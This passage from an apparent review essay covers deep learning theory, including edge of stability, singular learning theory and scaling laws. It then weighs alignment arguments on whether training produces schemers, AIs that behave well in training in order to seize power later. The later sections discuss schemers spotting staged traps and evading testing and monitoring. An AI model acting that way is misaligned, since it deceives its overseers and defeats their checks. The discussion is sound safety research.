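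Other models keep more detail. *Edge Flow* (2026) tracks the size of the swings with a separate equation and reproduces how sharpness overshoots the limit and then settles. On a convolutional network trained with squared error, edge flow and the central flow both follow gradient descent closely. Rod flow represents two consecutive settings of the weights as the ends of a moving rod. According to *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), averaging rod flow over the cycles of sharpness gives the central flow, so the two describe the same motion at different levels of detail.

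These results refine the common claim that gradient descent tends to find flat minima. With tiny steps, gradient descent tends to move towards sharper regions. Larger steps stop sharpness from rising beyond 2/η, where η is the step size, but the equations don't imply that gradient descent moves towards the flattest solution available. Whether this limit on sharpness improves test error is a separate question, and the experiments on sharpness as a predictor had mixed results.

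### Singular learning theory

Central flows describe the path through weight space but don't explain why its endpoint generalises. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, instead addresses which regions of weight space are most probable given the data. It starts with a prior over the weights and multiplies the prior probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average training loss at that setting. Rescaling the result gives the posterior.

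A region of weight space is probable if it contains settings with a low loss, or if it contains many settings whose loss is nearly as low. Watanabe's free-energy formula combines the two. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight in the posterior before rescaling, so a lower F means a more probable region. For large n,

F ≈ n·L(w*) + λ ln n

where w* is the best setting in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. In a classical statistical model, where every parameter matters independently, λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are singular, meaning that different weights can compute the same function and some changes to the weights have no effect. Their λ can be much lower.

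The coefficient λ measures how quickly volume shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Three losses, each with two weights between −1 and 1, show how this rate can differ.

| Loss | Area with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 |
| w₁² | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | 4ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks these areas by factors of 10,000, 100 and 10. Unlike raw sharpness, λ does not change when one rescales the weights. In Dinh and colleagues' example with a single ReLU unit, λ is 1/2 at every point on the valley floor, however unequal the weights are.

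The formula predicts sudden changes in the posterior as data accumulate. Suppose one region has λ = 100 and another has λ = 500 but a loss lower by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the second region's better fit counts for 100 in its favour and its higher λ counts for about 3,700 against it, so the posterior concentrates on the first region. With a million examples, the figures are 10,000 and about 5,500, so the posterior concentrates on the second. The switch, known in the theory as a phase transition, happens at around 530,000 examples.

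Watanabe also showed that if the network can represent the true rule, the expected excess loss of Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n. A classical model with a million parameters needs about 50 million examples to reduce this to 0.01, but a singular one with λ = 5,000 needs only 500,000. The formula estimates the average excess loss rather than setting an upper limit on it, and it explains how a huge model can generalise without contradicting statistical theory.

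Researchers who apply the theory to real networks estimate a local learning coefficient around the trained weights. They run a noisy version of gradient descent near those weights and measure how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means that many nearby settings do almost as well. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and others tracked this estimate through the training of a small transformer with two attention layers and used the points where it levelled off to divide the run into stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow the current one, then learned longer common sequences. Later it formed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. The estimate therefore detects real changes in what a network computes, but it did not predict which ability would come next.

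Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2021 paper that compared stochastic gradient descent to a Bayesian sampler, published a criticism of the theory in 2023. He objected that its theorems describe Bayesian posteriors, whereas networks learn by gradient descent. He also argued that a preference for low λ explains good generalisation only if the functions with low λ happen to be the right ones. A model with one parameter u that always predicts the number 5 + u³ is an example. If the true number is 5, λ is 1/6 under squared error, and for any other number it is 1/2. This singular model is biased towards 5 only because its designer chose that constant, so the bias need not help it generalise.

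Defenders of the theory largely accept this. They reply that the theory removes an old reason for expecting large models to fail, and that showing that generalisation is possible is different from explaining why it happens. Some expect the posterior probabilities of different regions to govern where gradient descent tends to go, but they say this has yet to be proved. The formula also holds as the number of examples, n, grows for a fixed network, and it isn't clear that the λ ln n term decides between functions at the sizes people use.

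The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is divided. Fan and colleagues found that low-loss regions shrink as the training set grows, which fits the trade-off in the formula, since more data should favour better-fitting regions with less volume. But Pakman and colleagues found in 2026 that random solutions did clearly worse than trained ones, so sampling from a posterior and running an optimiser can produce different results from the same data. Their networks had binary weights and therefore no smooth valleys, so the experiment tests whether conclusions about the posterior carry over to training, not the learning coefficient itself. The 2025 results on grokking also conflict. Zhang, Shang and colleagues found that generalising solutions take up more volume in total, while Fan and colleagues found less volume around the individual network that generalised.

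The edge of stability is another reason for caution, because where gradient descent can settle depends on its step size, and a posterior has no step size. With a step of 0.01, gradient descent can't settle where the sharpness is well above 200, however much posterior probability lies there, but with a step of 0.001 it can. Favouring flat regions is therefore different from favouring wide ones, though the two may frequently agree because wide regions are often flat too.

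### Scaling laws and transfer across widths

The most useful regularities give much less information about what happens inside the network. Scaling laws describe how the final test loss falls as the network's size, the amount of data or the computation used in training increases. Simon and colleagues report that, within one family of architectures, the loss follows a power law in each of these quantities. If the exponent for data were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the loss by about a fifth, and halving the loss would take about 1,000 times as much data. An engineer can fit the curve to small training runs and use it to estimate the loss of a large one.

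That makes a scaling law a better forecast of average performance than the bounds computed so far, though it comes without a guarantee and has to be measured first. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponent from the dataset and the architecture. Proposed explanations include the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, power laws in the tasks themselves, and the way networks pack many features into few units. The exponent may also depend on the optimiser. A scaling law also doesn't predict which function training will produce, because two language models with the same average loss can give different answers to the same question.

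Learning-rate transfer addresses a practical problem, which is that the best learning rate, or step size, usually changes as a network gets wider. To see roughly why, suppose the output is a sum over m units, each with an activity h of about 1 multiplied by an output weight. For a given error, a gradient step with learning rate η changes each output weight by about ηh, so the output changes by about η times the sum of h², which is ηm. Doubling the width therefore doubles the effect of the same step. Dividing the learning rate for these weights by m removes this dependence on width.

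Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out such rules for all the layers of a deep network at once, asking how the starting weights and learning rates must scale with width for training to remain well behaved in an infinitely wide network. Every workable choice leads to one of two kinds of limit. In one, the network's features stay frozen, as in kernel theory. In the other, which the maximal update parameterisation (μP) produces, the features change as the network learns. With μP, the best learning rate for transformers trained on a collection of Wikipedia text stayed nearly constant as their width increased, while under the standard rule it fell. People can therefore tune a small network and reuse the settings for a large one.

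Here a theory of training made a prediction that engineers could check and use. But the prediction concerns only one setting of the optimiser, and it would hold whether or not the trained network generalised. The mathematics also strictly applies only to networks of infinite width. Simon and colleagues say that it does not fully explain how well transfer works at ordinary widths, where the best settings stabilise faster than the theory requires.

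A similar rule holds for stochastic gradient descent. Doubling the learning rate and batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the training path nearly unchanged. Theorists derive this rule by treating training as smooth motion with random noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that this approximation can't be right everywhere, because with full batches the noise vanishes and the equations reduce to gradient flow, which fails to describe training at the edge of stability.

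### Will there be a scientific theory of deep learning?

Simon and colleagues see results like these as the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. They compare scaling laws and the edge of stability to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which people discovered by measurement and explained later. They also rely on solvable models, infinite limits, rules for setting learning rates and other hyperparameters, and the observation that different networks often learn similar things. Unlike with most physical systems, researchers know the equations of training exactly and can record every weight.

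Much of this work assumes that real networks approximate infinitely large ones, as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and call it the discretisation hypothesis. On this view, finite size saves computation but is otherwise usually harmful. The hypothesis would be false if finite size were shown to bring a general benefit that nothing else can provide. Nobody has yet proved the hypothesis or even made it fully precise.

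They claim little about how training leads to one function rather than another that also fits the data, writing that it is "not clear how a good function is selected" from everything a network can express. They find it plausible that networks are biased towards simple functions and that learning is a form of compression, but say that theorists still have to show how architecture and training bring this about. Their open problems include whether deep networks minimise any precise notion of complexity, and why lowering the curvature of the loss sometimes improves generalisation.

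A reviewer writing for AI safety researchers thought the title overstated what the paper achieved. The reviewer complained that most of the theory explains facts people already knew. Its main practical success is the scaling of learning rates, and one could find those rules by trial and error or from a toy model. The reviewer also thought learning mechanics was not ambitious enough, because it describes averages over many weights and examples and does not try to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one.

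The first complaint is partly unfair to the work on the edge of stability. The limits for momentum were calculated on quadratics, and the sharpness of networks turned out to stop rising at them. The central flow predicts the size of the swings in each direction without being fitted to them. These are real predictions, but they concern sharpness, loss and distances between weights. The second complaint is harder to answer, and Simon and colleagues mostly agree with it. They compare their programme to physics and leave the study of particular mechanisms to interpretability research, which they compare to biology. They hope the two will help each other.

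The reviewer soon took back part of the criticism. After reading more of the work on infinitely wide networks, they concluded that μP came out of several years of cumulative research, with predictions that experiments had confirmed, rather than from one gifted researcher working alone. They still think the field is far from establishing a theory that explains why stochastic gradient descent generalises, why particular architectures work and which features a network will learn. They also think that the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues and the counterexamples of Nagarajan and Kolter still count heavily against the older bounds, and that the work on wide networks does not address the puzzles those papers raised.

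## What arguments about AI alignment assume about training

No theory so far predicts which function an ordinary network will learn out of all those that fit its training data. Some forecasts about advanced AI depend on which one it learns. These forecasts come from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. One of the most debated is about scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

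During training, a schemer can behave just like an AI that has the intended goal, so both fit the training data equally well. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, explains the problem with an example from Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and it could classify every training example correctly by either colour or shape. When the colours are swapped, networks consistently classify by colour. Only the inductive bias of training can explain this, and Hubinger thinks that bias also determines whether training produces an honest AI or a schemer.

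### Counting goals

Carlsmith considers an AI that plans ahead to reach its goals and understands that it is in training. Suppose its developers reward it for collecting gold coins in each episode, which is roughly one attempt at a task. Four kinds of AI would earn a high reward:

- an AI that wants gold coins in the episode, as its developers intended
- an AI that wants something else that almost always comes with the coins
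- an AI that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which has some long-term goal and collects coins so that it can pursue that goal later

The counting argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal, because there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals, while a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, since any of these could be a reason to do well in training.

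Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and has doubts about it. The conclusion follows only if training is about equally likely to pick each model. Someone whose area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because they prefer the food. Training may likewise favour one kind of model over another.

Selection can also overcome a very large imbalance between schemer goals and other goals. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would then offset the imbalance, and Carlsmith understands that a very large training run may take more than a million steps. But the extra steps would have to remove schemers in particular, which would happen only if scheming lowered the reward or the inductive bias worked against it.

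Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the hazy counting argument, which he describes as "unprincipled and informal". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training would avoid it. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human AI that developers train with standard methods on long, varied tasks. This estimate also reflects doubts about whether scheming would work, because training might keep changing a model's goals however well the model behaved.

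### Simplicity, speed and the path of training

Hubinger says researchers don't understand the inductive bias of training very well, so he works through two possibilities. Under what he calls high path dependence, repeated training runs can produce very different models, depending on the path each run takes. Under low path dependence, all runs produce much the same model, and general properties such as simplicity determine which model that is.

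Hubinger's story for high path dependence begins with a network that has only a rough stand-in for the intended goal, such as a faulty detector of gold coins. Later, the network learns how its training works. Gradient descent could then correct the stand-in through many small improvements, or it could turn the stand-in into a long-term goal. The second change would give the model its own reason to do whatever training rewards, so its performance would improve at once. Hubinger thinks this route is shorter, so gradient descent is more likely to take it. Carlsmith finds a similar story fairly worrying, but he questions whether gradient descent could make the change in small steps that each raise the reward. Nobody has measured the length of either route in a real network.

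For low path dependence, Hubinger divides a model into knowledge of the world, a method of planning and a goal. Every capable model needs much the same knowledge and planning, so the difference in description length comes from the goal. An honest model's goal has to specify what the developers want, or at least point to it correctly, while a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal. The schemer's advantage in simplicity therefore grows as the developers' aim gets more complicated.

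A preference for fast computation would disfavour schemers, because they have to work out that pleasing their trainers serves their own goal. Hubinger doubts that this will prevent scheming, because he thinks such a preference makes models generalise worse. He cites translation networks of different sizes, where the smallest network that fitted the training data had the worst test loss. But a smaller network has fewer parameters as well as doing less computation, so the result counts against that kind of simplicity as much as against speed.

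Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but he thinks the advantage is tiny. All the models need concepts such as honesty and reward, if only to do well in training, so an honest model only has to mark a concept it already has as its goal. If a model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits can single out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer needs at most about 50 fewer parameters out of a trillion. Carlsmith guesses that the schemer's extra reasoning outweighs this advantage, since it must also keep checking whether an apparent chance to escape is real or a trap.

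Whether a 50-bit advantage in simplicity is small depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, 50 out of a trillion is negligible. But if training picks models with probability proportional to 2^(−length), as under a description-length prior, 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of 2^50, or about a quadrillion. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be assuming that training works this way, but does not assume it himself. They therefore disagree about the size of the advantage largely because they disagree about inductive bias.

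Carlsmith is also cautious because training that selected very strongly for simple goals should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, whether or not that goal had anything to do with their training. For example, an AI that had learned to collect gold coins might want as much hydrogen as possible. He finds this implausible. If goals that matter during training are simpler for a model to adopt, that simplicity also favours the intended goal.

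### The same argument for overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the counting argument to whether trained networks generalise or overfit. A network that generalises has to get new examples right, while one that overfits can give almost any output on them, so there are many more ways to overfit. By this argument, training should almost always produce networks that overfit, but in practice trained networks usually generalise.

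One illustration is a network that learned to add numbers from 0 to 9,999 after seeing 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power 99,999,008 functions fit the examples. On any new pair, only about one in 20,000 of them gives the right sum. If training picked one of these functions uniformly at random, the network would get almost every new problem wrong, but networks do generalise on this task.

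The bad solutions can be found in practice. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and others added a reward for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was below 53% on a task where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks lay close to the good one in parameter space.

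Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A die can have any orientation in the air, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner, so treating all orientations as equally likely gives the wrong prediction.

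*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about drawing a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random distance along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random. Each method treats something different as equally likely, and one can only choose between the answers by knowing how the chord is actually drawn. For AI, one would need to know how training selects a model.

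A commenter on that essay argued that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of minds, so the choice of method hardly matters. The author replied that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs easily. The author still accepts that a count is some evidence, but considers it weaker the less it resembles the way people train AI systems.

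Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model has a separate goal to count. They think a network learns many habits that depend on context, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. This is a fair objection to Hubinger's division into three parts, though Hubinger himself doubts that real models will follow it closely. But the worry remains, because developers still need to know how those habits will make a model act in situations that training did not cover.

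Their final estimate of the probability of scheming that arises without anyone intending it is 0.1% or less. The overfitting example does not support such a low figure. It shows that one way of estimating the probability is unreliable, which leaves the probability unknown.

Scheming also differs from overfitting in an important way. More data rules out functions that overfit, because they get some of the new examples wrong. But as one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observed, a capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal, so more examples of the same kind don't rule out any of its possible goals. Another commenter was more optimistic because of a video-game experiment. An AI trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level had learned simply to go right. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training episodes fixed this, but that AI was far too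 simple to scheme.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings or programs, and that simple functions have far more of these than complicated ones do.

An invented example shows how much this changes the result. Suppose all programs are 1,000 bits long. A program that memorises the training examples needs 200 bits to store them, and the remaining 800 determine its output on other inputs. A program that computes the correct rule needs only 50 bits and ignores the other 950.

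| What the program does | Number of different functions | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises the examples | up to 2^800 | 2^800 |
| Computes the rule | 1 | 2^950 |

Memorising looks almost certain when we count functions, but counting programs instead favours the rule by 2^150 to 1. A valid count of functions therefore need not predict overfitting. Choosing weights at random has a similar effect when the architecture gives simple functions a larger share of parameter space.

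Applying the same method to scheming requires estimating how many bits each kind of model needs. Hubinger's defenders point out that a schemer's description can leave the bits for its goal unspecified, since any values will work, while an honest model needs those bits to be correct. But the schemer may need extra bits for the reasoning that connects its goal to good behaviour in training. If specifying the intended goal takes b bits and the extra reasoning takes c, the odds in favour of schemers are 2^(b − c).

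If b is 50 bits, Carlsmith's upper figure, and c is zero, schemers are favoured by about a quadrillion to one. If c is 60 bits instead, honest models are favoured by about a thousand to one. Nobody has measured b or c. One commenter argued that c should be close to zero for a powerful AI, because any such AI can already plan and deceive, but Carlsmith suspects that a schemer's reasoning might need parameters of its own, which would make c larger.

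In this form, counting and simplicity are the same argument. Another commenter asked what counting still adds once each possibility is weighted by its simplicity. Belrose and Pope likewise object that if a description language gives short codes to likely outcomes, calling schemers simple only restates the claim that they are likely. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* raises a similar objection to explanations of ordinary generalisation.

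### What each side would need to know

To forecast scheming, one would need to show that training gives schemers, as a group, more probability than non-schemers with the same reward. This requires a measure over parameter settings rather than goals, and evidence that gradient descent selects models roughly in line with that measure. Such agreement can't be assumed, because the experiments with random sampling found that trained and random networks can differ considerably. If the path that training takes affects the outcome, one would also need to know which goals a network forms early in training and how easily gradient descent can change them.

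Confidently predicting that scheming won't occur requires the same knowledge. Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of the right kind. They say deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. They also say networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape.

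Neither tendency settles the matter. Language models can reason through many steps by writing them out, so the depth of the network limits them less. Any model that follows instructions must respond very differently to "send the email" and "don't send the email", so training can produce sharp differences in response to similar inputs where the task requires them. To weigh these tendencies against the advantage of a simpler goal, someone would have to express the tendencies and that advantage in the same units.

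Hubinger uses the number of bits "underwater" to describe how strongly training favours schemers. At 10 bits, or about 1,000 to one, a modest change to training might reverse the preference. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training completely. He thinks the number is above zero but does not know how large it is.

Counting the schemers in a sample of networks is difficult. In the sampling experiments, researchers could separate good solutions from bad ones by testing them on new images, but a capable schemer would pass the corresponding test.

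### The precision a bound would need

The description-length bound cannot show which of two functions training will select, even though it assigns each function a complexity. The following calculation, which does not come from the literature on scheming, shows why.

Take 50,000 training examples and two functions that fit all of them. One has a complexity ln(1/P) of 1,000 nats under some prior P, and the other has 1,050 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Without the small term for the confidence level, the limits on their error are

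√(1,000 / 100,000) = 0.100 and √(1,050 / 100,000) ≈ 0.102

so the guarantees differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. The prior probabilities differ by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Both functions fit the data perfectly, so the data leave these odds unchanged. If training really did sample from the prior, it would practically never return the second function in preference to the first. Someone who knew only that the bound was about 10% could not tell which of the two the network had learned.

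The sharper formula for interpolating solutions does not help, since it gives 0.020 and 0.021. With more data, a bound can become a tighter guarantee but less able to separate the two functions. Using 100 times as many examples reduces both limits, and the difference between them, to a tenth of their previous values but leaves the prior odds unchanged.

Calculating the odds directly requires knowing the complexity to within a few nats, but compression gives only an upper limit. The difference of 50 nats is about 9 bytes, while the two compressed versions of LeNet-5 for MNIST differed by almost 6 kilobytes. These were different trained networks, but the gap shows how strongly the measured size depends on the method.

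Even exact complexities would not be enough to compare groups of functions, because the groups may differ in size. If each function of the first kind is e^50 times as probable as each function of the second, but e^50 times as many of the second kind fit the data, the two groups are equally likely. The same problem arises with scheming, because schemers may be individually improbable but very numerous. The comparison also assumes that the prior in the bound matches how likely training is to produce each function, and an equally valid prior could reverse the order of the two functions.

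### Functions that differ only on other data

Even a bound that gave the exact test error could not distinguish between functions that differ only on inputs the training data's source doesn't produce, because the bound covers only new data from that source. In Cotra's example, the colour rule and the shape rule both have zero error as long as colour and shape remain perfectly correlated.

The same applies to a schemer that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to seize power. If such opportunities never occur in the source of the training data, its error is identical to an honest model's. If they make up one in a million situations, the two error rates differ by at most 0.0001 percentage points, and a sample of 50,000 examples has about a 5% chance of including even one. A held-out set of the same size is just as unlikely to include one.

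Developers can look for the difference by staging fake opportunities. Hubinger expects this to expose some early schemers, but he warns that a more capable model may recognise the trap. Training a model on the cases where it was caught could make it honest, or it could make it more cautious about when to act. Either change would remove the bad behaviour from the test. Carlsmith is more hopeful that constant monitoring and testing would force a schemer to spend a lot of effort telling real opportunities from traps.

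Even without scheming, networks often behave alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and others at Google named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently in other conditions.

One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model fitted to the first weeks of cases. Early growth depends on the infection rate minus the recovery rate, so many pairs of rates fit equally well. Suppose cases grow by about 10% a day. If people stay infectious for 5 days on average, each person infects 1.5 others at the start, and the epidemic eventually reaches about 58% of the population. If they stay infectious for 20 days, each infects 3 others, and it reaches about 94%. Both forecasts fit the early data, and D'Amour and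 colleagues showed that which one a fitting procedure returns can depend on its starting values.

They found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard 50-layer image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images but varied much more on images with distortions such as pixelation. In a medical task, networks that detected eye disease equally well on familiar images differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They found similar problems in language processing and in predictions from health records.

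Hubinger cites a related result for BERT, an early language model. Researchers fine-tuned it many times on the same data, and some of the resulting models generalised in completely different ways on other tests. The architecture, data and optimiser settings stayed the same, so these three were not enough to predict what a particular network would do on unfamiliar inputs. A theory of selection would have to predict how often each kind of behaviour occurs, or explain how the random seed leads to it.

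These results support the premise that good performance in training does not determine later behaviour. The networks behaved differently because they relied on different features of the input, not because they planned to deceive, so the results are not evidence that networks tend to scheme. They also suggest a practical remedy: testing models under the conditions where people will use them, although this works less well for a model that can recognise a test.

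In the 2025 position paper *You Are What You Eat*, Simon Pepin Lehalleur and others argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely used general systems. They want a mathematical account of how patterns in the data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. Several of them work on singular learning theory, which they see as a possible foundation. The paper does not yet supply an account that could be used to estimate the probability of scheming.

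Simon and colleagues also list rigorous foundations for AI safety among the goals of their proposed theory of training. They hope the theory will identify the variables that matter in large models, which would help regulators and researchers who study the models' internal mechanisms. But they describe the present understanding of deep learning as "primitive". Moreover, a theory that predicts only averages could not distinguish a schemer from an honest model if both had the same average loss throughout training.
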